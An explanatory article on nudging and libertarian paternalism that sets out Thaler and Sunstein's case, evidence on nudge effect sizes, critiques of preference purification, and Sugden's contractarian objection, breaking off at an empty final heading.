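# Contractarian and opportunity-based objections to nudging and libertarian paternalism

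## What are nudging and libertarian paternalism, and who objects?

Nudging means steering people's choices by changing the order, wording or default of their options while leaving every option open. Libertarian paternalism is the view that governments, employers and firms may nudge people for their own good. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named and defended this view in two 2003 articles and popularized it in their book *Nudge* (2008). Some critics hold that nudges do not work. Others, above all the economist Robert Sugden, take a contractarian approach, in which the purpose of normative economics (the part of economics that makes recommendations) is to advise individuals on agreements that each can accept as being in their own interest. They object that nudging relies on the designer's view of what people truly want, and that nobody can recommend it as such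 an agreement to people who never asked for it.

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to people, including their order, wording, prominence and defaults. A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, such as the ringtone on a new phone. Someone who designs a restaurant menu, putting the steak at the top and the soup in small print, is a choice architect, whether or not they consider how the layout affects what people order.

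Framing is the choice between descriptions that carry the same information. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) give the example of a patient considering a risky operation. Patients agree to it far more often when told that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead. Doctors are prone to the same effect.

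A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing incentives. Thaler and Sunstein add that it must be easy and cheap to avoid. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who texts a forgetful heart patient a reminder to take his medicine. The text counts as a nudge because the patient can ignore it without penalty, whereas a fine for missed doses would not count.

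### The cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known illustration concerns Carolyn, a fictional director of food services for a large city school system. Without changing any menu, she has dozens of schools display their food differently. Some put desserts first, some last, and some in a separate line; some put French fries at eye level, and others carrot sticks. She finds that rearranging the food can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. These results are also fictional, and Kelly points out in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* that the example assumes, and does not prove, that food order influences food choice.

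Carolyn has to settle on some display, and her friends and coworkers make five suggestions:

1. Arrange the food so that the students end up best off, all things considered.
2. Pick the order at random.
3. Arrange the food so that the students take what they would choose on their own.
4. Feature the products of whichever suppliers pay the largest bribes.
5. Maximize profit.

Thaler and Sunstein favour the first suggestion. They concede that random order is fair in a way, but it would leave children at some schools with a less healthy diet than children at others. The problem with the third, modest as it seems, is that Carolyn has no display-free choice to copy if the children's choices depend on the display, as they did in her experiment. She is too honest to consider the bribes. Profit has some appeal, but pursuing it would be hard to reconcile with a job in a school district if it made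 the children less healthy.

The two 2003 articles tell the cafeteria story with shorter lists of options, but they include a nastier one, in which the director tries to make the customers as obese as possible. Compared with her, the benevolent director looks like the only decent one. Sunstein and Thaler accept that competition limits what a director can do, since a cafeteria with healthy but terrible food will lose its customers, but they think she still has plenty of discretion.

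### What Thaler and Sunstein claim

In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) begin their case for steering people's choices by attacking a belief they ascribe to many economists, that people always, or usually, choose in their own best interest. They call this belief testable and obviously false. Part of their evidence is a study of retirement savings by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi, who used employees' latest investment statements to show each of them the range of retirement incomes to expect from three unlabelled portfolios: the employee's own, one that copied the average choice of colleagues, and one that copied the median choice. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. A sceptic could answer that the investigators had merely presented the options differently and got a different choice.

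The libertarian half of the view requires methods that leave people free to go their own way and keep it easy to depart from the architect's preferred option. How easy it must be is open to dispute. Thaler and Sunstein accept moving a cafeteria's desserts to another location, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one, because some diners would welcome the help in resisting and the rest can still get dessert. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, use the same relocation as an example of an arrangement that could become too burdensome to resist and so stop being a nudge.

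The paternalist part of libertarian paternalism is its aim, which Thaler and Sunstein defined differently in 2003 and 2008. In 2003 they counted a policy as paternalistic if the planner chose it to influence people in a way that would make them better off, measured "as objectively as possible". In 2008 the phrase became "better off, as judged by themselves". Under the first definition, a nutritionist with good data could in principle certify that a nudge had succeeded, whereas under the second, the as-judged-by-themselves criterion, that judgment belongs to the person choosing the food. Thaler later wrote that he and Sunstein "just want to reduce what people would themselves call errors".

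Sunstein writes that he and Thaler still openly embrace a mild form of paternalism, and that the new criterion limits what the paternalist may aim at. He compares this paternalism to a satellite navigation device, which is supposed to find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. He calls it paternalism about means rather than ends.

In their 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein recommend that a planner who cannot tell which arrangement makes people better off use a cost-benefit analysis where one is feasible. Otherwise, they suggest three substitutes for measuring welfare directly. The planner can adopt the arrangement that most people would pick if they had to state a choice, require everyone to state one, or choose the arrangement from which the fewest people opt out, a test that favours automatic pension enrolment. Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge that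 the first substitute may be circular, because the majority's choice may itself depend on the starting point. The whole programme rests on the inevitability argument, the claim that because every arrangement of options influences choice, planners may pick the one with the best effects.

### Paternalism without coercion

Libertarian paternalism is not a contradiction in terms, because paternalism need not involve the bans and compulsion that many people associate with it. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden 2016) adopts a definition, proposed by Le Grand and New in 2015, that helps to show why. A government intervention is paternalistic towards someone if the government intends it to "address a failure of judgement by that individual" and to further that individual's own good. Both conditions concern the reason for the intervention, and neither requires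 force, cost or the removal of options. A government therefore acts paternalistically whenever it substitutes its own judgement of a person's good for that person's because it thinks the person is mistaken, whether it does so by rearranging products on a shelf or by passing a law.

Whether Carolyn's fruit display is paternalistic depends on her reason for it. If she puts the fruit at the front because she thinks the children misjudge what is good for them, she meets both conditions for paternalism, even though every dessert is still available. If she puts it there because it spoils fastest, she is not acting paternalistically, although the display and its effect on lunch are the same. A policy can also be coercive without being paternalistic. A ban on smoking in restaurants compels smokers, but if its only purpose is to protect the staff, it is not an attempt to correct smokers' judgement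 about their own lives.

Kelly bases an objection on the difference between influence and paternalism. He imagines a director who can feature either mixed greens with Chilean sea bass, which is better for her customers' health, or a local egg salad, which is better for the environment. If she features the egg salad, she steers her customers just as surely, but for the sake of people in general. The psychological evidence shows that position matters, but not whose good she should serve, so Kelly argues that the research gives no special support to paternalist nudges over any other kind.

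### How large are the effects?

Researchers usually express the strength of a nudge as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average outcomes with and without the nudge, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average *d* of 0.43, a small to medium effect.

Two replies in the same journal found an average effect close to zero after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of weak or unwelcome results to go unpublished. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a model that estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others, and found an average of −0.01. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over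 several such models and found 0.04. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Bad News For Nudges*, when Maier and colleagues split the nudges by type, those that alter the structure of a decision still had an effect of 0.12, while nearly all the other estimates were 0.02 or less.

A reanalysis from September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), criticises both corrections for assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91 percent of the published estimates are positive, a bell curve centred near zero can fit them only if a large number of nudges backfired and nobody published the results. That may have happened, but the same data would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired, and the models cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Replication Index also reports that the positive effects alone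 average 0.44 under one model and 0.26 under the other. These averages are weaker evidence for nudging than they may seem, because the positive half of any spread-out distribution has a positive average. A bell curve centred exactly on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give about 0.40.

The stronger point in the reanalysis is that a single average is not very informative for such a mixed collection, a complaint also made on Data Colada, a blog on research methods. The largest effect in the set (*d* = 3.08) comes from a real cafeteria, where customers ate more on days when the staff served bigger portions. But everyone who cleared the plate had the same score, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated *d*. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. One can also doubt that a bigger portion is a nudge.

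Still larger syntheses have not supported the original average. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and skills training, and found a mean effect of 0.173 that fell to 0.063 after correction. For nudges alone, *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarizes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses with some 30 million participants. The synthesis found a corrected average indistinguishable from zero and no dependable way to predict which nudges succeed. It also rated most of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality, so the failure to find a pattern may reflect the research as much as nudging itself.

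Large field trials are a better guide to what a government can expect. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two organizations that run nudge trials for public bodies, covering 126 randomized trials and 23 million people, so unpublished failures are much less of a concern. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the average nudge in these trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Similarly, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* found that text reminders increased COVID-19 booster uptake within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points, or 21 percent, which is roughly one extra booster for every 95 people who got a message. A health department may think this worth the price of a text. The relative increase is close to Carolyn's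 25 percent, but only about 5 percent of people got a booster in that month without a reminder, so the messages changed few people's behaviour. Some defaults, such as automatic pension enrolment, affect far larger shares of people.

All these numbers measure changes in behaviour, not whether the people who changed were better off in their own judgment. One relevant finding comes from *Emotion Beyond Bias*, an October 2026 article, which reports that nudges work better when they point to something the person already wanted, and that telling people about the nudge makes no difference to its effect.

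### The objectors

More effective nudges would answer the objection that nudges fail. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues from the meta-analyses and the poor replication record of social-science experiments that nudging may be much weaker than its adherents thought. Sugden sets the question of effectiveness aside as a separate argument. If a display doubled the amount of fruit children ate, every time and at no cost, it would answer the objection about effectiveness but not the contractarian one.

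Other philosophers also object to nudging on principle. Ivanković and Moles list some who find nudges manipulative, some who think they weaken people's control over their own deliberation, and some who doubt that they preserve freedom of choice as claimed. The contractarian case partly overlaps with these objections but rests on three claims of its own. First, the choice architect does not know people's true preferences, and such preferences may not exist if choices shift with the display even when nobody is making a mistake. Second, the people being steered have not consented, and a benefit that an expert foresees for them does not replace their consent. Third, a policy of steering treats a person as something for experts to manage rather than as someone with whom they must reach agreement. Perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences would answer only the first claim.

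## Can a choice architect know what people truly prefer?

The as-judged-by-themselves criterion requires a choice architect to find out what people judge to be good for them. She cannot infer this from their choices, because those are the choices she proposes to change. Thaler and Sunstein propose asking what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The answer gives a person's latent preferences, the consistent preferences that supposedly lie beneath the errors in their actual choices.

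Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find the same method in much of behavioural economics and borrow the philosopher Daniel Hausman's name for it, preference purification. Applied to an ordinary cafeteria customer called Joe, it has four steps:

1. Observe that Joe's choices are inconsistent. He takes cream cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is.
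2. Label some of those choices as errors, and trace them to a fault such as inattention or weak self-control.
3. Work out what Joe would choose without the fault.
4. Arrange the counter so that he tends to choose that.

Some economists use statistics to remove what they regard as biases from people's preferences. In a case that Infante and colleagues take from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about gambles between states of health. The answers conflict with expected utility theory, under which a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. So the analyst fits a more flexible model, with a function *w*(*p*) for the weight the patient gives to a probability *p*, and a number λ for how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. The analyst treats both as biases, sets *w*(*p*)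 = *p* and λ = 1, and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment. This calculation is much easier than justifying the claim that the patient's dread of losses was a bias rather than part of what the patient wanted.

Sometimes the justification is easy too. Energy suppliers often sell exactly the same gas or electricity under different tariffs, and customers who misread a complicated tariff pay more than they need to, when they would clearly rather pay less. A well-known experiment with coffee mugs offers no such clear standard. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received the mug and then considered selling it wanted $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to double its value, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

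### Social security numbers and the price of a noise

*Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden 2005) describes an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which an irrelevant number appeared to determine what people wanted. The subjects first heard an annoying sound. The experimenters then asked each of them whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number ($3.56 for a number beginning with 356). The subjects knew where the figure came from. Next they stated the smallest payments they would accept for listening for various lengths of time. The experimenters drew prices at random, and anyone who had agreed to listen at the price drawn had to do so and was paid. People with numbers above the median asked for 60 percent more than people with numbers below it.

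Sugden invents two typical subjects. Alan, whose number begins with 204, wants $3.55 to hear the sound, and Betty, whose number begins with 835, wants $5.76. Neither has misheard the sound or miscounted the money, and neither figure looks wrong by itself. To purify Alan's preferences, an economist would have to find out how much he would want if he had never thought about $2.04, and there may be no such amount.

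Attempts to replicate anchoring effects of this kind have had mixed results. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they had repeated a version of the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The 60 percent is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a stray number usually affects a price. The case against latent preferences does not depend on that figure, because it requires only that some choices vary with irrelevant features, as they do with the mugs. Sugden adds that people given the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes change their answer about a quarter of the time.

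### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on a model of human beings for which there is no psychological evidence. In this model, an inner rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell. Inattention distorts the information that reaches the agent, limited cognitive ability causes errors in its calculations, and weak self-control blocks its decisions. The economist tries to identify the preferences the agent had all along.

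The argument for nudging requires that customers who made no errors would have consistent preferences, whatever the display. Thaler and Sunstein start from the observation that the display affects what customers choose. If it would also affect what error-free customers choose, the cafeteria director still can't tell which display serves customers' true preferences. Yet nobody has identified a mental process that produces consistent preferences. Attention explains why Joe takes the cake when it is at the front, and equally why he takes the fruit when that is at the front. Neither explanation involves a preference that one of the displays has frustrated.

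Many psychologists distinguish System 1, which is fast and automatic, from System 2, which is slow and reflective. Infante and colleagues argue against treating System 2 as the inner agent. They say it evolved later and seems mainly to support System 1 when that system runs into difficulty, so it may not be able to rank every option by itself.

Their test case is an imaginary man called SuperReasoner. *Nudge* makes fun of economists who assume that people think like Einstein, remember like an IBM supercomputer and have Gandhi's willpower. SuperReasoner has all three abilities and is otherwise like Joe. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his pleasure and his health. If he concludes that the fruit is better, he will take it wherever it stands. But if his reasoning doesn't settle how to weigh pleasure against health, he will still be drawn, like Joe, to whatever is at the front, and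 he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by choosing it. Hausman, who defends purification, accepts that sound reasoning can leave two options unranked. SuperReasoner could make up a ranking for the sake of consistency, but it would be arbitrary, so the director could not learn anything about Joe's preferences from it.

Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* proposes to understand rationality structurally, by how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedurally, by the reasoning behind them. This may answer the complaint about psychology, but the director still would not know what to put at the front, because Joe could make his attitudes fit together by always ranking cake above fruit or always ranking fruit above cake.

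### Two readings of "as judged by themselves"

Sugden argued in 2016 that Thaler and Sunstein's criterion has two readings, and that *Nudge* switches between them. On one reading, a person's judgement is something they actually endorse, perhaps in a calm moment, and still acknowledge while failing to act on it. For example, Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that his dinner guests were eating too fast, and they thanked him, though they could still have gone to the kitchen to eat more. It is reasonable to say that they wanted the nudge.

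On the other reading, the judgement is that of a hypothetical version of the person who makes no errors. Sugden imagines Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and thinks he eats sensibly. *Nudge* recommends help for people in Bill's position, because they may get no warning before a heart attack. Such help may be good for Bill's heart, but it does not correct anything he would call an error.

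The difference matters because people have many reasons for ignoring expert advice. Jane, another of Sugden's characters, is overweight, knows what dieticians recommend and usually chooses the cake. She might say she cannot resist it when she sees it. She might equally say that she enjoys rich food and does not want to live to a great age, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that the experts will have changed their minds in a few years. A psychologist could find a bias behind each of these answers, but Jane admits to a failure only in the first. Sugden and Sunstein disagree about how many people would give that answer, which is an empirical question.

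Sunstein replied in 2017 by sorting the cases into three categories. In one, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps them act accordingly. Edna, a professor, thinks her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to joining, and she is glad when the university enrols her automatically. In another, people know they have a self-control problem, like the smoker who wants to quit and finds that gruesome pictures on the packet help. Sugden agrees that the criterion makes sense in both. He and Sunstein disagree about the third, in which people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself creates the preference.

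### Nudges that produce their own approval

Sunstein is candid in his examples of this last category. Mary's default health plan is Bronze, which costs less than Silver or Gold but covers less. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world where her default is Gold, she prefers Gold and doesn't want to switch either. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing how much he has to lose without it, and he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against it, stressing how much he has to lose by having it, and he agrees again.

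Mary and Thomas will say that they are better off whichever way the architect steers them. Sunstein concedes that the criterion then cannot select a single nudge, and that the architect must study welfare directly or find out what informed people actively choose. But he maintains that the criterion still rules out some nudges. Gretchen used to enjoy high-calorie lunches and enjoys salad now that her employer has moved the salads to the front. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the criterion.

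This is a weak safeguard, because an insurer that wanted to sell Gold plans could satisfy it in Mary's case as easily as a benevolent employer. Sunstein admits that it may not be comforting to count a nudge as a success because it has changed people's preferences, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

Sugden replies that the approval may not even last. Suppose that Thomas agrees to the operation but, shortly before staff wheel him into the theatre, reads a medical website that dwells on the risks. He may now wish that he had refused. For Sugden, Thomas's preferences were context-dependent throughout, meaning that they varied with how the same options were presented, and the doctor changed only the presentation. Thaler and Sunstein need latent preferences to decide between Thomas's judgement in the consulting room and his judgement outside the theatre.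 Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives does not obviously solve the problem because, as Infante and colleagues point out, the weight people give to each part of their lives depends on what they happen to be thinking about.

### Respecting only informed choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have a method that does not assume hidden, consistent preferences. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim restates it and doubts that such preferences exist. He thinks it more likely that people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose, and may weigh them differently each time. He distinguishes direct judgements, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about the means to those outcomes. He would let the economist overrule a choice only when it rests on a misinformed judgement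 about means.

Bernheim's example is Norma, who must pick one of two closed boxes. The red box contains apples and the yellow one pears. She has looked inside both, but misremembers and picks the yellow box, thinking it contains bananas. Her choice counts as a mistake if she misunderstood her options despite having the information, and would have picked the red box if she had understood them. If she prefers pears to apples, her bad memory has done no harm.

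After discarding the mistaken choices, the economist ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the remaining choices conflict, the economist leaves the options unranked. For example, if someone's informed choices imply that an object is worth $3 to them in one frame and $5 in another, the economist reports its value to them as a range of $3 to $5.

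This modesty avoids most of the problems with the inner agent, but it also removes most of the guidance a nudger wants. Nudges work only where choices depend on presentation. If Joe understands the cake and the fruit equally well under both displays and still chooses differently, the method ranks neither food above the other. To justify steering him towards the fruit, the director would first have to show that one of the displays misleads him.

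Bernheim tried to show something similar about investments in an experiment with Ambuehl and Lusardi. They offered people pairs of investments that differed only in description. In his illustration, one investment is $10 that grows by 6 percent a day, compounded, for 15 days, and the other simply pays $24 after 15 days. The two pay almost the same amount, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is $23.97. Someone who forgets that interest earns interest will expect only 10 + (15 × 0.60) = $19 from the first. If a person values the two differently and fails a test on compound interest, the experimenters discard the valuation of the first and take the valuation of the second as correct. The gap between the valuations is the most that the person can lose by misjudging the first investment. Lessons in compound interest improved people's knowledge but, by this measure, did not make them better off on the whole, because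 their valuations changed in response to the lessons' motivational rhetoric and not their substance.

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a reply to critics of his 2018 book, Sugden accepts that Norma's choice of box was an error but rejects the reasoning about compound interest. Investment firms describe the same fund by its annual return or by what $1,000 put into it years ago would be worth today. Sugden compares these descriptions to two languages, neither more correct than the other. If a person cannot translate between them and so values the fund differently under each, that does not show which valuation is wrong. Ordinary investors may never split the decision, as the theory does, into forecasting the cash and judging how much they mind waiting for it.

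That is convincing for an investor who has made no forecast, but less so for one who expects $19 and will be surprised to get $24. She has a false belief about a fact that matters to her, as Norma does about the pears. The experimenters could tell the two apart by asking how much the investment will pay. Bernheim recommends factual questions of this kind, and the answers would be better evidence of a mistake than scores on a compound interest test.

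### Starting from what matters to a person now

The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts much of Sugden's critique but thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives it. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) begins with a difficulty about hypothetical preferences. Someone who already had all publicly available information might no longer want to read or learn, but that does not show whether learning is in the person's interest now, while they still lack that information.

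Thoma starts from the desires people currently have about features of their options, such as taste, cost and healthiness. In her view, economists may correct errors in a person's reasoning about which snack serves those desires, but they must not replace the desires themselves. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat has made a mistake by her own standards. When a customer's desires are too vague to settle whether health or taste matters more, Thoma holds that neither the healthier nor the tastier snack is determinately better for him, and that economists should leave the matter open. She also sets a high burden of proof for calling any choice a mistake.

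Sugden answers that a person's sense of what matters may respond to passing cues as much as their choice of snack does. Joe may care more about his health while he is looking at the fruit. This is a serious objection to anyone who wants a complete ranking of Joe's options. It does less damage to Thoma's view, because her ranking can have more gaps, but at every gap the director has to choose a display without guidance from Joe. Thoma also raises a doubt about her own position. If we respect people's judgement even when they are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it is not clear why we should overrule them when they are wrong about the means.

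### Learning from people whom the default does not move

When a person's choices conflict, an economist can look to other people's choices for help. Goldin and Reck (2018) do this in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, using the records of a company that switched its pension plan from opt-in to automatic enrolment. Under the opt-in rule, 49.1 percent of employees joined, and under automatic enrolment, 85.9 percent stayed in.

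They assume that the employees under the two rules are comparable, that the default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, and that people who would choose the same thing under both rules prefer it. An employee who joins when joining takes effort would also have stayed in a plan that enrolled her automatically, so 49.1 percent want the pension whatever the default. An employee who opts out would also have stayed out under the old rule, which gives another 14.1 percent. Together they make up the 63.2 percent of employees whom the default does not move. If *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the shares enrolled under the opt-in and automatic rules, the share of these consistent choosers who prefer the pension is

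*Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁) = 0.491 / 0.632 = 77.7 percent.

The other 36.8 percent follow whichever default is set, so their behaviour does not reveal what they prefer. Estimates for the whole workforce depend on what one assumes about this group.

| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer the pension |
|---|---|
| The default may push some people in the opposite direction | At least 35.0% |
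| The default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| As above, and the people it moves resemble consistent colleagues of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| As above, but people follow the default when choosing for themselves is not worth the trouble | 69.2% |

Goldin and Reck show that an economist can learn a lot about people's preferences without claiming to observe them directly, and probably most of these employees did want a pension. But automatic enrolment changes the behaviour only of the 36.8 percent whose choice depends on the default, and the evidence about their preferences is the weakest. The share of them who prefer the pension is 70.9 or 56.1 percent, depending on which of the last two assumptions is used. The method also doesn't remove any bias that operates under both rules, such as an impatience that keeps someone out of the plan whatever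 the default. And if the people whom the default moves have no preference of their own, there is no preference to estimate. Goldin and Reck accept that some readers may hold this view, and say that those readers should limit their conclusions to the consistent choosers.

### What a planner would need to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman use the point about missing preferences to object to all forms of behavioural paternalism. They argue, in a passage of *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that Thoma quotes, that if preferences do not exist apart from the act of choosing, the planner has no fixed standard for calling a choice deficient. Thoma answers that a person's desires can serve as that standard. This works when the desires are clear enough to judge the choice deficient by them, as with the vegetarian and the mince pie.

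Even a planner who had such a standard would need to know much more. In an earlier article, *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), Rizzo and Whitman list what she would have to learn, including how strong each bias is, what people already do to counteract it, and how one bias interacts with another. Suppose a man's impatience leads him to save less, while overestimating how long he will live leads him to save more. If these errors roughly cancel out, a planner who corrects only his impatience will make his saving worse by his own standards.

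It is also not always clear which of two motives is the bias. Economists often model impatience by multiplying the value of everything in the future by an extra factor below one. They then treat that factor as a defect and the long view as the true preference. Bernheim, who does not oppose behavioural welfare economics, replies that the same equations fit the opposite interpretation, in which people are happiest living in the moment and think too much about the future. He wonders whether the usual interpretation reflects successful workaholics' belief that everyone else should be more like them.

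### Easy cases and hard ones

These doubts are weaker when a person already has an aim, such as crossing a road safely or paying less, that does not change with the presentation, and someone else can check whether the choice serves it. For example, American visitors to London sometimes look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Bernheim would pull such a pedestrian back and expect to be thanked. Norma's boxes and the energy tariffs are similar. An architect who corrects a misremembered fact does not need a theory of latent preferences.

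Joe's choice between cake and fruit is a hard case because the display can affect how much he cares about pleasure and health, as well as what he notices. Many real decisions have an easy part and a hard part. If Gold cost Mary more than Bronze in every possible year, sick or healthy, and covered nothing extra, choosing it would be a plain error, like picking the more expensive tariff. But Gold normally gives her more protection for more money, and the default seems to influence how much she thinks that protection is worth. Similarly, a doctor can make sure Thomas understands that 90 percent alive and 10 percent dead describe the same operation, but he may still be more frightened when he hears the death rate.

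Sugden paraphrases Sunstein's response to the whole critique as saying that people so obviously make errors, with such clear effects on their welfare, that neither "error" nor "welfare" needs a definition. That is a fair response in the pedestrian's case. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein argue similarly about diet, calling it fantastic to suppose that everyone is eating the right things when obesity is widespread. But Sugden observes that they do not identify the errors of reasoning that obese people are making. They infer that there must be some because the results are bad for health, but Jane, who would rather enjoy her food than live to a great age, does not judge her lunch by its effect on her health.

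## Why does a contractarian refuse to recommend a nudge that nobody chose?

Sugden's contractarian argument, which he set out in 2013 and developed in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, begins with the question of whom an economist's advice is for. Suppose a canteen director knew from perfect data that a fruit display would add two years to Jane's life. An economist who recommends the display still has to say whether the advice is for the director, who can act on it, or for Jane, who will eat the lunch and would rather have the cake within reach.

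### Advice to a planner and advice to the parties

Conventional welfare economics advises a benevolent planner, an imagined impartial decision-maker who wants the best outcome for society and has the power to bring it about. An Econlib review of Sugden's book places this approach in a long neoclassical tradition of looking for policies that improve social welfare. The economist adds up everyone's gains and losses and tells the planner which policy produces the largest net gain. No real government is such a planner, but imagining one affects what counts as good advice, because a policy that leaves some people worse off is still worth recommending if others gain enough.

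A contractarian writes for people who might reach an agreement with one another. The recommendation takes the form "each of you will benefit if all of you agree to this". It "must be addressed to the individuals whom it will affect", in a line Econlib quotes from the book.

Sugden takes this model from the economist James Buchanan, who built on the work of Knut Wicksell in the 1890s. Buchanan held that whether to supply a public good and who pays for it should be decided together. Suppose three neighbours are considering a street lamp that costs $900 and is worth $500, $300 and $200 to them. A planner who looks only at the total value of $1,000 would put up the lamp however the neighbours split the bill. But if each of them pays $300, the third neighbour loses $100, and a contractarian has no argument to offer her. If they pay $450, $270 and $180, all three gain, and the contractarian can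 recommend the lamp to each of them.

A nudge that Jane does not want puts her in the same position as the third neighbour. The economist cannot tell her that the fruit display serves her interests as she sees them, because she does not think she is making a mistake. He can recommend the display to the director instead, but then he is treating the director as a planner who decides on Jane's behalf. Sugden says that libertarian paternalism "lacks a valid addressee".

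This argument works even if Jane's preferences are inconsistent. In *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, Sugden (2008) argued that markets work by mutual advantage, which does not depend on coherent preferences. He was replying to some economists' claim that inconsistent preferences make paternalism unavoidable because somebody has to decide which of them count. If Joe buys cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, he and the canteen agree to both sales, and nobody has to decide which purchase showed his true preference.

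Sugden declines to judge Jane's lunch from the standpoint of an outside moral judge. He therefore does not claim that nudges do more harm than good or that the fruit display violates Jane's rights, and he says explicitly that bad consequences are not his reason for ruling out paternalism. The planner's adviser may be quite right that the display would do a lot of good.

The argument also assumes that people can make agreements for themselves. It makes an exception for children and people who lack mental capacity, because somebody else has to decide for them. This exception covers the most famous nudge, since Carolyn's customers are schoolchildren, so one could accept everything Sugden says and still let her put the carrot sticks at eye level. The objection does apply when an employer copies her display in a canteen for adults.

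### Nudges that pass the test

Some cash machines return the card before they release the money. People come for the money, and some would leave without their card if they got the money first. This order steers their behavior, but no customer wants to lose a card, and the bank could explain the design on the screen without embarrassment. An economist can recommend it to both the customers and the bank without a theory of anyone's latent preferences.

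Insurance small print is a similar case. Sugden thinks most consumers would admit that they do not read all of it when they renew a policy. A consumer who admits this could reasonably approve of a regulator that works out which clauses matter most and requires insurers to make them prominent. The economist must first advise people of an error they are liable to make, and they must accept that advice before he tries to show them that the regulation serves their interests.

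A person can also hire a choice architect. Someone who pays a dietician to plan her meals, or asks a friend to hide the biscuits, has agreed to be steered. Some gambling websites offer a "panic button" that lets customers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. Sugden cites a news report that customers of one British firm with 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users each week. The other customers could carry on betting as before.

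Sunstein offers the satellite navigation device as an example of mild paternalism, but it looks like another form of hired help. Sugden answers that if the device is paternalistic, so are the road atlas, the car mechanic, the chef and the gardener. Everyone could then embrace paternalism, but the word would no longer have a useful meaning.

Neither Sunstein nor Sugden objects to the navigation device, but they disagree about more than what to call it. Sunstein asks whether the help concerns means or ends, while Sugden asks whether the person engaged the helper. These tests give different results if a city orders experienced taxi drivers, for their own good, to follow the device's directions. Sunstein could call this paternalism about means, since the drivers would still choose their destinations, but they would not have engaged the helper, as Sugden's test requires. Most of the nudges in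 dispute resemble the taxi order more than a device that drivers choose for themselves, although people are free to ignore a nudge.

Sugden's contrasting case comes from Sunstein's defence of fuel economy mandates, which require car manufacturers to reach a set average efficiency across the cars they sell. These are regulations rather than nudges, but Sunstein's argument for them also appeals to consumers' own good. He argues that buyers give too little attention to running costs even when a label states them, so the mandates save buyers money and "give people what they really want". Sugden asks whether car buyers themselves believe that they neglect the label's information. Unless they believe this, he says, a contractarian argument for the mandates cannot even begin.

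Sunstein could still take his figures to the buyers and try to convince them. Some would surely be convinced, but others would reply that they had seen the running costs and wanted the bigger engine anyway, and the mandate would apply to them too. Sugden's example has a milder form of this difficulty, since he says only that *most* consumers would admit to skipping the small print. But prominent clauses barely inconvenience a careful reader, whereas a mandate may raise the price of the car a buyer wanted or take it off the market. A mandate could also have other justifications, such as cleaner air, that do not depend on any mistake by the buyer.

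### Does welfare matter more than agreement?

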